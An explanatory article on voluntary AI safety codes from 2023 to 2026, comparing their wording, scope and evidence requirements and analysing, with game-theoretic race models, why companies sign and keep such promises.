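# Voluntary industry codes of conduct for AI safety and their role in building international trust

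## What is a voluntary AI safety code, and what is it for?

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises at the White House about the safety of their artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Among other things, they promised to test their systems before release, guard them against theft, and tell the public what the systems could and could not do. The Biden administration listed the promises under the headings of safety, security and trust in a White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), but attached no penalty to any of them. The Associated Press reported the same day, in a story Fortune ran as *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow…* (2023), that nobody had settled who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

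The deal is an early example of a voluntary code, which is a published set of safety practices that companies agree to follow although no law requires them to sign. Companies that publicly agree to a code are called signatories. Governments negotiated most of the later codes too. The codes mainly address dangers from the most capable AI models, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and systems that escape their operators' control.

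### Some technical terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds one. How a code defines the frontier can determine which companies have obligations under it. The July 2023 commitments to the White House covered only models more powerful than any that had been released at the time. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when eight more companies signed that September, the administration changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under the July wording, a company some way behind the leaders could have signed and then released new models to which the commitments didn't apply.

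Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies them can run the model, which is why codes include measures for developers to protect them.

In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and search a model for weaknesses and ways to misuse it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) caution in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low, because testers with little time or access often miss bugs.

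A capability threshold is a level of model ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must take a specific action. For instance, if a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, the developer might have to tighten security or hold back the release.

In an external audit, a person or firm outside the company checks whether its safety practices match its promises. This differs from red teaming, which examines the model itself.

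### What a voluntary code is not

A law binds a company whether or not the company agrees to it, and the state can punish a breach. Examples are the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, and California's SB 53, which requires openness about safety frameworks and incidents. Voluntary codes and laws can be linked. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but it is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, which they must obey even if they don't sign the code.

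A technical standard, usually written by a standards body, specifies how to do a task. A company can apply all or part of one without announcing it or promising anything. Codes often borrow from standards. Under the September 2023 text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, signatories agree to join a forum for developing and adopting shared standards, and the text gives as an example the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST.

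A safety framework is a single company's published policy on which model capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do if a model reaches them. People easily confuse frameworks with codes because one of the main codes is largely a promise to write a framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers made a shared commitment to publish one each. Each company set its own thresholds, and Bengio and colleagues show that these vary a good deal.

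A treaty is an agreement between states, so companies cannot join one. Its duties fall on governments, which must then make their own companies comply. By the end of September 2026, Singapore had proposed such a treaty, a United Nations framework convention on AI safety, according to a headline beside The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

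The definition also excludes government guidance that nobody signs, such as China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in 2025. The safety pledges that 17 Chinese companies made in December 2024 are a voluntary code.

### The codes from 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: seven companies sign the White House commitments. Eight more join in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.
- September 2023: Canada publishes a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI.
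- October 2023: the G7 group of rich democracies publishes an International Code of Conduct through its Hiroshima Process. In 2025 it adds a reporting framework, a common questionnaire through which companies publish how they apply a code.
- May 2024: 16 developers from several countries sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- December 2024: 17 Chinese companies make safety pledges under the AI Industry Alliance of China, which updates them in 2025.
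- July 2025: the EU publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. More than two dozen companies have signed by December.
- February 2026: Indian and foreign developers sign the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.
- September 2026: six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI).
- December 2026: the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, publishes the Dumfries House Principles, which it worked out with several leading developers.

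Some of these may not count as safety codes. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the New Delhi text as a pair of safety commitments. But according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026), the signatories mostly agreed to study how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Time observed that the text did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk.

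### Four questions to ask of any code

The word "voluntary" covers arrangements that have little in common. Four questions separate them:

1. Who wrote it?
2. Who signed it?
3. What evidence of compliance does it require?
4. What follows a breach?

The White House brokered a set of AI commitments in 2023, which 16 companies eventually signed. The companies agreed to publish reports on significant new models but, as Wang and colleagues point out, made no general promise to show the public how they were meeting the other commitments. The commitments specify no consequences for a breach.

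The G7 reporting framework provides better evidence because companies describe their practices under common headings. At least 20 developers have done so, according to Bengio and colleagues, but these are still the companies' own accounts. On the last question, the EU code differs from the others because it has a legal backstop, meaning a law, or a credible threat of one, that applies if self-regulation fails.

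Even the first two questions are hard to answer for the Dumfries House Principles. They began with a meeting that King Charles called in September 2026 and took shape in what the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) calls "confidential discussions", so outsiders cannot tell which sentences the companies asked to add or remove. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories and adds that it is unclear how far the principles bind anyone. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) uses the more cautious phrase "developed with". Helping to draft a text does not make a company a signatory unless it also promises to obey it.

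Official labels are a poor guide to the fourth question. President Trump called the September 2026 Accord "morally binding". It now has deadlines, and Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December. LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding, but says in the same article that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses them.

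### What codes are supposed to achieve

The most obvious aim is to raise the minimum that every signatory does for safety. Competition pushes that minimum down, because a company that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. If every company reasons this way, they all test less than they would like. The hope is that a common minimum puts cautious companies at less of a disadvantage, because their rivals have to meet it too.

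Codes can also get companies to share information. One developer may discover a new way to get round a model's safeguards, and the others would want to know before someone uses it against their models. The companies that signed the White House voluntary commitments in 2023 promised to work towards sharing such findings with each other and with governments.

Another argument for a voluntary code is that it can serve as a trial run for law. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies pilot different ways of meeting a commitment and pursue goals other than limiting their legal risk. Safety frameworks are the best example so far. A few developers began publishing them in 2023, the Seoul signatories promised them in 2024, and California's SB 53 required transparency about them in 2025. Legislators therefore had existing documents to look at when they drafted the law, though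 this sequence doesn't prove that the codes caused it.

Others value codes for the opposite reason, that they may make a law unnecessary. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described the Accord as Washington formally adopting industry self-regulation as its response to a run of AI safety failures. Duball interpreted it similarly in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The people involved disagreed about what they had made. Basu reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the president, treated the matter as settled, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who signed the one-page Accord, called it "a start".

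A code can also harmonise practice between countries. A company that operates in forty countries would rather follow one set of practices than forty, and countries whose legal systems would never produce the same statute can still share a code. The Biden administration had this in mind in 2023 when it consulted 20 other governments on the commitments, including Japan, the United Kingdom, Kenya and Brazil, but not China. It said it wanted the commitments to support the G7's Hiroshima Process.

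Finally, codes are meant to reassure the public at home and governments abroad. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, which The Straits Times reported alongside the Accord, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed at the White House that the public must be confident the technology works as intended. Foreign governments are harder to reassure because they have their own companies to protect and, in some cases, reason to suspect that a rival's safety promise is a way of buying time.

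### Where the purposes conflict

One code cannot serve all these aims, and the sharpest conflict is between preparing for legislation and putting it off. Someone drafting a code to prepare for legislation wants definitions that a legislature could copy, a clear scope, and records that a future regulator could use. Someone who hopes to avoid legislation cares more about well-known signatories than exact duties, which are a liability because a company can visibly fail to perform them.

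The Biden administration presented its code as a forerunner to regulation. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the second round of signatures as a step to take while the administration worked urgently on regulation. Under the September text, the companies keep their promises until regulations on "substantially the same issues" take effect. By Basu's account, the Accord of 2026 refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations, though Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

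Vague drafting alone doesn't reveal the motive behind a code. Wang and colleagues found the wording of the 2023 commitments often too vague to show what would count as keeping them, and had to break the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could assess anyone. Yet the sponsors of those commitments said they wanted a law. Haste, or the need to get seven competitors to agree, may explain the vagueness as well as a wish for delay would. A sponsor's intentions also don't determine what happens to a code. The commitments were a stopgap meant to lead to Biden's executive order on AI, but a later administration rescinded the order while nobody undid the commitments, and in September 2026 Washington was still relying on self-regulation.

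Encouraging experiment also conflicts with making companies easy to compare. If every company tries its own way of meeting a promise, everyone may learn something, but a foreign official has little basis for comparing two companies. Bengio and colleagues found substantial variation among safety frameworks and among the reports that companies file under the G7 scheme. Candour also makes it harder to reassure the public, because a company that reports every near miss gives its competitors useful warnings but gives the public more to worry about.

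### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an expectation that someone will behave well, and trustworthiness means deserving that expectation. People may trust a careless company or distrust a careful one.

A code can change how trustworthy a company is without changing how much others trust it, or the reverse. Suppose a company signs and, as a result, hires more testers and locks down its model weights. It has become more trustworthy even if nobody outside notices. Another company that signs and changes nothing may well gain trust anyway. Wang and colleagues warn of this case when they write that a public commitment can give "the illusion" of significant action. To an outsider, the two companies can look identical. Secrecy makes them harder to tell apart, but it is sometimes justified. A developer with excellent protection for its weights may not want to publish the details, because they could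 help thieves. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what companies had disclosed, and they acknowledge that a company could be keeping a promise without having published proof.

For these codes, the relevant kind of international trust is a government's or public's justified expectation that developers in another country will act safely, held strongly enough to affect its own choices. The expectation is justified only if there is evidence that the developers are trustworthy. It must also affect choices, so diplomatic courtesy is not enough. A government that welcomes a foreign code in a press release but keeps racing to match the companies that signed it does not trust those companies in this sense.

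## What do the main codes ask developers to do?

The main codes have similar headings but different requirements. They differ most in what a company has to do once it finds that a model is dangerous. Under the 2023 White House commitments, a company has to look for dangers and report on them. The G7's Hiroshima code adds that the company should reduce them. Under the commitments made at Seoul in 2024, it must also decide in advance how much danger is too much, and stop if it can't get the danger below that level.

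### The White House commitments

The commitments take up only three pages. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the text that the first seven companies agreed to in July 2023. It contains eight promises:

1. **Red-teaming.** For every major public release, insiders and outside experts look for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, control of physical equipment, self-copying, and bias.
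2. **Information sharing.** Companies work towards telling each other and governments about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get round safeguards.
3. **Security of model weights.** Only staff who need unreleased weights for their jobs get access to them. The company stores the weights securely and runs a programme to detect insider threats.
4. **Rewards for finding flaws.** The company sets up bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who report weaknesses, or adds its AI systems to a bounty programme it already has.
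5. **Marking AI-generated content.** Audio and images carry a watermark or other sign of origin, and the company offers a tool for checking whether its system made them. The promise doesn't cover text.
6. **Public reports.** Each significant new model comes with a report on its safety tests, its limitations and its effects on society.
7. **Research on harm to society,** including bias, loss of privacy and risks to children.
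8. **Work on major problems,** such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber defence.

Some of these commitments, such as having a bounty programme that covers the company's AI systems, are concrete enough to tell whether a company has kept them. Others, such as the general commitment to "advancing privacy", are so broad that it is hard to imagine a company failing to keep them.

The biggest omission is that none of the eight commitments requires a company to fix the problems its red team finds or to withhold a model because of them. The White House wrote in its introduction to the July text that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them to the public, but that duty isn't in the list of commitments. The detailed wording on red-teaming and reports also refers to public releases, which seems to exclude models a company uses only internally.

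### What the change of scope did

The July text applied only to new models that were "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier." The September text lowered the threshold to include any new model more powerful than the signatory's own current best.

Suppose the best model on the market scores 100 on some overall measure of ability, and a smaller company's best model scores 70. If the smaller company releases a model that scores 85, the September wording covers it but the July wording does not. If it releases a cheap model that scores 65, neither wording applies. For the company that already has the best model in the industry, the two wordings cover the same releases.

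The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that the July commitments didn't cover systems only as capable as GPT-4, then the best general-purpose model, and apparently didn't cover specialised systems either. The September wording helps little with specialised systems, because a company with a strong general model could still release a narrow biology model outside the commitments if it wasn't more powerful "overall".

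The meaning of "current" is also unclear in both texts. If it refers to the day a company signed, nearly every new model from the July signatories is now covered, since GPT-4 is long out of date. If it refers to the day of release, the threshold rises with each advance, and a dangerous model that only equals the best existing one is not covered.

The administration widened the scope but softened some of the duties. In July, companies promised to give significant attention to all the listed dangers when red-teaming. The White House's September text adds "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". It also makes red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy law, other regulations and "contractual obligations". The contract exception could be large because companies write their own contracts. A company that has promised a customer confidentiality, for example, could cite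 the contract as a reason not to share a finding.

These edits have a reasonable explanation. The eight companies that joined in September included Adobe, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce, whose businesses have little in common. A company that makes image software, for example, has little reason to test whether it can help someone with pathogens.

### The Hiroshima code

G7 leaders agreed their code on 30 October 2023. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan published the official text, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. In it the governments call on organisations, which may include universities and public bodies, to take eleven actions:

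1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with both internal and independent testing.
2. After release, watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and deal with them.
3. Publish each system's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses.
4. Share safety information and report incidents to other developers, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk.
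6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Mark AI-generated content where this is technically feasible.
8. Give priority to research that reduces risks.
9. Give priority to systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and use them.
11. Manage the quality of data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

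Much of the G7 code comes from the White House commitments, in places almost word for word. Its additions include monitoring systems after release and assessing nuclear risks, the risks of models that train other models, and the risk of chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

The code's most important addition, which appears outside its numbered list, is that organisations "should not develop or deploy" advanced systems in ways that promote criminal misuse or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, among other harms. The White House commitments contain no similar provision. But the code does not define a substantial risk or set out a procedure for deciding whether one exists.

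The rest of the wording is loose too. Many actions apply only "as appropriate" or in proportion to the risk, and each jurisdiction may implement them in its own way. It is also harder to say who has agreed to the code. Wang and colleagues note that companies haven't signed it as they signed some national codes, though the text allows organisations to endorse it.

### The Seoul commitments

More companies joined the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) after the summit, and the government added them to its list in February 2025. An archive of AI policy documents keeps a copy of the full text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories reaffirm a list of practices that closely follows the eight White House promises. They then take on a chain of duties that neither earlier code contains:

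1. **Assess the risks** of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. **Set thresholds** at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. The company explains how it chose them and gives examples of intolerable situations.
3. **Describe the safeguards** that will keep risks within the thresholds, and how the company will choose them.
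4. **Say in advance what happens when a model reaches a threshold.** The company continues only if it assesses that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, it doesn't develop or deploy the model at all.

Each company had to publish all this in a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares such policies to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, not to fire escapes, which limit the losses once a fire starts.

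This chain is valuable because the company sets its limit early. A year before a launch, it doesn't yet know which product the limit will delay. If it set the limit after testing, with customers waiting, it would have a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it had found was tolerable.

The remaining duties concern accountability and openness. Companies should assign staff and resources to the work, explain what part outsiders play, and report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the details with trusted bodies such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".

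The commitments define frontier AI narrowly, covering only general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A signatory some way behind the leaders may therefore have no model that the chain applies to, even if its newest model is far more dangerous than its last. The White House had dealt with this problem in September 2023.

### Canada's code, and a comparison

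Canada's industry department, ISED (2023), published a code for general-purpose generative systems in September 2023. It has six outcomes, such as safety and transparency, and a table of 18 measures. The table shows which measures apply to developers, which apply to "managers" (the organisations that run a system), and which are extra duties for systems available to the public. For example, developers of public systems are to commission third-party audits before release and describe the types of training data they used.

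On paper, a third-party audit before release is a stronger check than anything in the White House text. But only a few of the 46 signatories, such as Cohere, build large general-purpose models. The others include a bank, a property-brokerage regulator and a charity for blind people. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft haven't signed.

| | Precision | Scope | Evidence required | Duration |
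|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House, 2023** | Mixed: some promises are concrete, others very broad; no duty to act on test results | July: models beyond the industry's best. September: models beyond the signatory's own best | A public report on each significant new model | Until regulations cover substantially the same issues |
| **Hiroshima, 2023** | Low: eleven broad actions, many "as appropriate" | "The most advanced AI systems", with no capability cut-off | Public reports on significant releases; since 2025, an optional questionnaire | No end date; governments review the text as needed |
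| **Seoul, 2024** | High on the order of steps; each company sets its own thresholds | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | A published safety framework and public information on how the company applies it, with exceptions | No end date; companies may change their approach if they publish reasons |
| **Canada, 2023** | Medium: 18 measures, divided by role | General-purpose generative systems, with extra duties for public ones | Third-party audit before public release; published information on capabilities and training data | No end date |

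The optional questionnaire is the Hiroshima reporting framework, under which 25 organisations had published reports by May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*.

Later codes mostly build on these elements. Signatories of the EU's 2025 code also write safety frameworks, with risk tiers based on measurable capabilities. Chinese companies pledged in December 2024 to assess their models before releasing them. Some 2026 codes focus on particular mechanisms. In September, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms that November.

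### One dangerous model under three codes

Suppose Aldgate, an imaginary developer, has signed the September White House text and the Seoul commitments and has endorsed the Hiroshima code. Its new model, Heron, is more capable than any model on the market. Three weeks before release, testers discover that Heron can find unknown flaws in common server software and write working attacks on them. With its help, someone with little training could break into a hospital's network.

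**White House.** Aldgate has done most of what it promised if it has looked for cyber risks, using both its own staff and outside experts. It must keep Heron's weights secure until release. It must also publish a report covering the safety tests, but it can leave out anything that would be irresponsible to disclose. It should work towards sharing its findings with governments and other developers, though the text sets no deadline and a contract might excuse it from sharing them.

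Aldgate could release Heron on schedule, with its hacking ability intact, without breaking any of the eight promises. According to the text, cyber capabilities can be useful for defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system".

Under the Hiroshima code, Aldgate should reduce the risk before release and watch for misuse afterwards. If a substantial risk remains, it shouldn't release Heron. But Aldgate decides which safeguards are appropriate and when the risk is no longer substantial. It might train Heron to refuse requests for attack code, find that the refusals hold up in most of its tests, and launch. The code contains no numerical threshold or test that a critic could cite to argue that this was reckless.

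Under the Seoul commitments, Aldgate's next steps depend on its own safety framework. Suppose the framework sets a threshold at any model that lets a novice carry out a damaging attack on critical infrastructure, and counts hospitals as critical infrastructure. Heron has reached that threshold, so Aldgate must follow the process it published, add safeguards, and assess the risk again. If it can't bring the risk below the threshold, it has promised not to release Heron or develop it further.

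Aldgate still has a good deal of freedom, most of which it used when it wrote the framework. The Seoul text doesn't list the dangers a framework must cover. Both earlier codes name cyberattacks, but the Seoul text doesn't include them as a risk to assess, so Aldgate could have set its cyber threshold at a level Heron doesn't reach. Aldgate also judges its own test results, and it could revise the framework a week before the launch if it published the change and gave its reasons.

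The outcome also depends on Aldgate's competitors. If a rival already sold a slightly better model, the September White House text would still cover Heron, as long as Heron was Aldgate's best model. But Heron would arguably no longer count as frontier AI under the Seoul definition, so the only one of the three codes with a procedure for stopping the release might not apply, even though the danger to the hospital would be the same.

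### Can anyone break a vague promise?

Critics often say that these texts are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has broken them. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments gives this some support. Two of the researchers separately made 480 yes-or-no judgements about whether companies had shown that they were keeping particular parts of the commitments. They agreed on 75.6% before discussion, and the group named ambiguous wording and uneven detail in companies' documents as core sources of the disagreements.

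Wang and colleagues also disagreed with some of the companies. Meta, for example, claimed to have kept the information-sharing promise by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing that went beyond what was already public. The wording of the promise doesn't clearly rule out either reading.

The criticism doesn't apply to every promise. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a specific document by a set date, and anyone can check whether a company has published it.

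Defenders of loose wording reply that signatories need room because their businesses differ. They have a point, since even an exact promise can be irrelevant to many of the companies that make it. Wang and colleagues gave many companies full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images only because those companies don't make models that produce any. Others promised to protect model weights although they largely don't develop models.

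But this is a reason to ask different companies for different promises, each of which can be exact. Canada's table assigns promises by role. Wang and colleagues point to another example, the White House's 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft have separate obligations that reflect the platforms they run.

Differences between legal systems justify more of the looseness, especially in the Hiroshima code. A text for many countries can't easily override national privacy law or specify which regulator should receive an incident report, which explains why the code leaves the methods open. But legal differences don't explain why it leaves "substantial risks" undefined, since a model that helps a novice attack a hospital is about as dangerous in one country as in another.

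Nobody yet knows exactly which test results show that a model is too dangerous, and I find this defence more persuasive than the other two.

The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds, which avoids fixing one in 2024 that might have been wrong. How precise the commitments are therefore depends on what the companies then wrote.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest 34%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that leaving companies discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. But a company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would score 54%, which suggests that uncertainty explains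 only part of the vagueness.

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to develop or release a model. But all twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on unmeasurable terms like "severe", so an outsider can't tell how much risk would stop a company from going ahead.

Adding a legal penalty doesn't remove this difficulty. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The law may even encourage companies to word their frameworks loosely, since exact promises are easier to enforce.

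## Why would a company sign a safety promise and keep it?

A company can have strong reasons to sign a safety code but only weak reasons to comply with it, because signing costs very little and compliance can be expensive.

### Reasons to sign

Most of what scholars know about these motives comes from older industries. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) treats an industry's reputation as a commons, a resource that all members share and any member can damage. Outsiders usually can't tell careful companies from careless ones, so they may blame a whole industry for one company's accident. After the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984, investors marked down other chemical companies as well as Union Carbide, which owned the plant. AI developers are probably in a similar position. If one company's model helped someone shut down a hospital, its competitors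 could also face new laws.

Lenox considers the threat of law the most obvious motive, because an industry that can show it polices itself may escape costlier rules. In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had environmental codes. Several were in industries that the public distrusted, such as chemicals, oil and paper. Drug makers had no plans for a code, even though their products can have deadly side effects. Nash attributes this to patients seeing the benefits of medicines for themselves. If she is right, public distrust leads to codes more reliably than danger does, and AI companies are natural candidates because they worry the public so much.

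Customers can also push companies to sign. The American textile makers that joined their industry's voluntary code tended to supply brands such as Levi's and The Gap, which had their own codes of conduct. But Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that people who didn't build a complex AI system will struggle to judge how safe it is, so buyers can't easily pay more for a safer one. A signature might serve as evidence of safety, but only if careless companies don't sign too.

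Staff and investors also influence whether a company signs a safety promise and keeps it. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, note that technology employees have shown they care how their products affect society, and Lenox adds that public hostility makes it harder to hire and keep good people. Investors have a reason to support safety promises because they lose money when a scandal hits the industry, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that shareholders may press a company to cut corners once a competitor gets ahead, even if its managers meant what they signed.

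### Three ways a code can fail

**Free riding** means sharing in the benefit of a code without bearing its cost. Suppose each company that follows a code spends 10 to do so and adds 50 to the value of the industry's reputation, and companies share that benefit in proportion to their market share. A company with 40% of the market gets back 20, so it gains by joining. A company with 5% gets back only 2.5, so it does better by staying out and still benefiting from the others' efforts.

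Lenox and Nash describe roughly this pattern. Large companies sustain a code because they have most of the reputation at stake, and Lenox reports evidence that enough of them may stick with it despite the free riders. He also suspects that outsiders don't much mind when small companies stay out. The same may not be true of AI, where a developer with few customers could still build a dangerous model.

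**Adverse selection** means that the wrong companies join. Membership gives some legal protection, since a company that can show it followed the industry's usual practices looks less negligent in court. This protection is most useful to the companies with the most to hide. If nobody screens applicants or expels members, careless companies will sign too, and outsiders can no longer learn anything from a signature. Lenox found signs of this in the chemical industry's code, which dirtier companies were more likely to join.

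**Moral hazard** arises after a company joins. The company may sign in good faith, discover that membership protects it whether or not it does the work it promised, and do less. Lenox also describes a slower version, in which courts judge each member by what the other members do, so the members can all slacken together and still meet the standard.

Checks backed by expulsion can deal with companies that join carelessly and members that slacken, but not with free riders, which never joined. Competition law generally forbids companies to act together against outsiders, for instance by boycotting them, and a member facing a penalty can leave. The remaining option is to reserve the benefits for members, for example by persuading governments to favour them when buying.

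### A race between two companies

A group of researchers around The Anh Han, of Teesside University in England, built a mathematical model of the pressure to cut corners. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, set out the basic version:

1. Two companies race to complete a number of development steps, W. The winner takes a prize, B. If they tie, they share it.
2. In each round a company works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs a little extra and moves the company forward one step. Unsafe work moves it s steps, where s is greater than 1.
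3. A company that always works unsafely has a probability p of a disaster in which it loses everything. A company that always works safely runs no such risk.
4. The race happens many times in a population of simulated companies, which tend to copy whichever companies earn more.

Companies also earn a little in every round, but these earnings hardly matter when the prize is large and can be won soon. The following results are for that case.

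In this example, an unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one (s = 1.5) but has an even chance of losing everything (p = 0.5). Payoffs are in units of prize per round (B divided by W). If both companies are safe, they tie and get 0.5 each. If only one is unsafe, it can win the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, or 1.5 per round, but the risk cuts its average payoff to 0.75, and its safe rival gets nothing. If both are unsafe, they share the 1.5 and face the same risk, so they average 0.375 each.

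| Payoff to a company | Its rival works safely | Its rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **It works safely** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **It works unsafely** | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Whatever the rival does, unsafe work pays better. So both companies work unsafely and get 0.375, when they could have had 0.5.

Two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones when 1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, which means p > 1 − 1/s. Han and colleagues in effect determine which behaviour spreads by comparing what each earns against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The row totals in the table show that safe behaviour earns more when 1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)(s + s/2), which means p > 1 − 1/(3s).

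If p lies between those two values, the companies are collectively better off working safely, but copying successful competitors leads them to work unsafely. For s = 1.5, this dilemma runs from p = 0.33 to p = 0.78. Below 0.33, the companies are jointly better off taking the risk, and above 0.78, the fear of disaster is enough to keep them working safely. The upper limit rises with more competitors, reaching p = 0.94 with five companies, because a single unsafe company can take the prize from the rest.

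Han and colleagues found that reciprocity doesn't help when the prize is close, even though it encourages cooperation in many repeated games. A reciprocating company starts safely and then copies its rival's last move. A rival that cheats gains half a step in the first round. The reciprocating company then matches the rival's speed but never makes up the half-step, so it loses.

When the prize is distant and companies depend on what they earn in each round, safe companies and copiers do well. So it matters a lot whether AI development really has one big prize within reach. Askell and colleagues are cautious about this, noting that companies entering a market later can often learn from the leader's mistakes, and that AI may be a race to stay ahead, with no finish line. But a company that believes in a decisive prize has the same reason to hurry whether or not the prize exists.

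### Adding a promise with a penalty

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a promise to the group's model of the race. Each company can offer beforehand to work safely, and the agreement holds only if both offer. A company that declines can work unsafely without penalty, but one that makes the agreement and then works unsafely loses speed in later rounds.

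Suppose the penalty is 1, which cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5. In a race of 100 steps, an honest company takes 100 rounds and an unpunished cheat takes 67. A cheat slowed by the penalty after its first unsafe round takes 198, so it loses the race.

That calculation applies if an outside institution does the punishing. If the honest rival has to do it, the effort slows the rival as well. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a competitor might punish misconduct by reporting it to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate. If this reduces the punisher's speed by 0.3, to 0.7, it finishes in about 142 rounds, still comfortably ahead of the cheat. It also gets the whole prize, which makes up for the lost speed.

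The punisher's advantage disappears when punishing reduces its own speed by about 0.5. If the reduction is 1, the punisher stops and the cheat slowly finishes the race alone. Cheating is still a poor choice, because a prize that takes 198 rounds to win, with an even chance of losing it, is worth about 0.25 per round, compared with 0.5 for keeping the agreement. But the punisher gets nothing, which would make its threat hard to believe if it could choose whether to punish.

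Han and colleagues ran the 2021 model with both costs, 0.3 and 1. The outcome depended on the risk of disaster:

- **Low risk.** Companies that openly declined to promise came to dominate, and worked unsafely.
- **The lower part of the dilemma range.** The most successful companies promised, kept their word and punished cheats.
- **Higher risk.** Companies worked safely without promising anything.

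The results were safer when punishers lost little by punishing cheats, while some cheats survived when punishers lost a lot. Punishment by an outside institution produced much the same pattern, although a penalty of 0.5, which only slows cheats to the speed of honest competitors, worked less well in the dilemma range.

The 2020 paper tested compulsory rules by having punishers slow down every company that worked unsafely, whether or not it had promised anything. This reduced unsafe work in the dilemma range, but when punishers could slow others a lot at little loss to themselves, it also suppressed risk-taking at low p, where the companies were jointly better off taking the risk. A regulator could avoid this if it knew p in advance, but for a new technology it seldom does. The best theoretical argument for a voluntary code is that the regulator doesn't need to know p, because companies that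 want to take acceptable risks can decline to sign.

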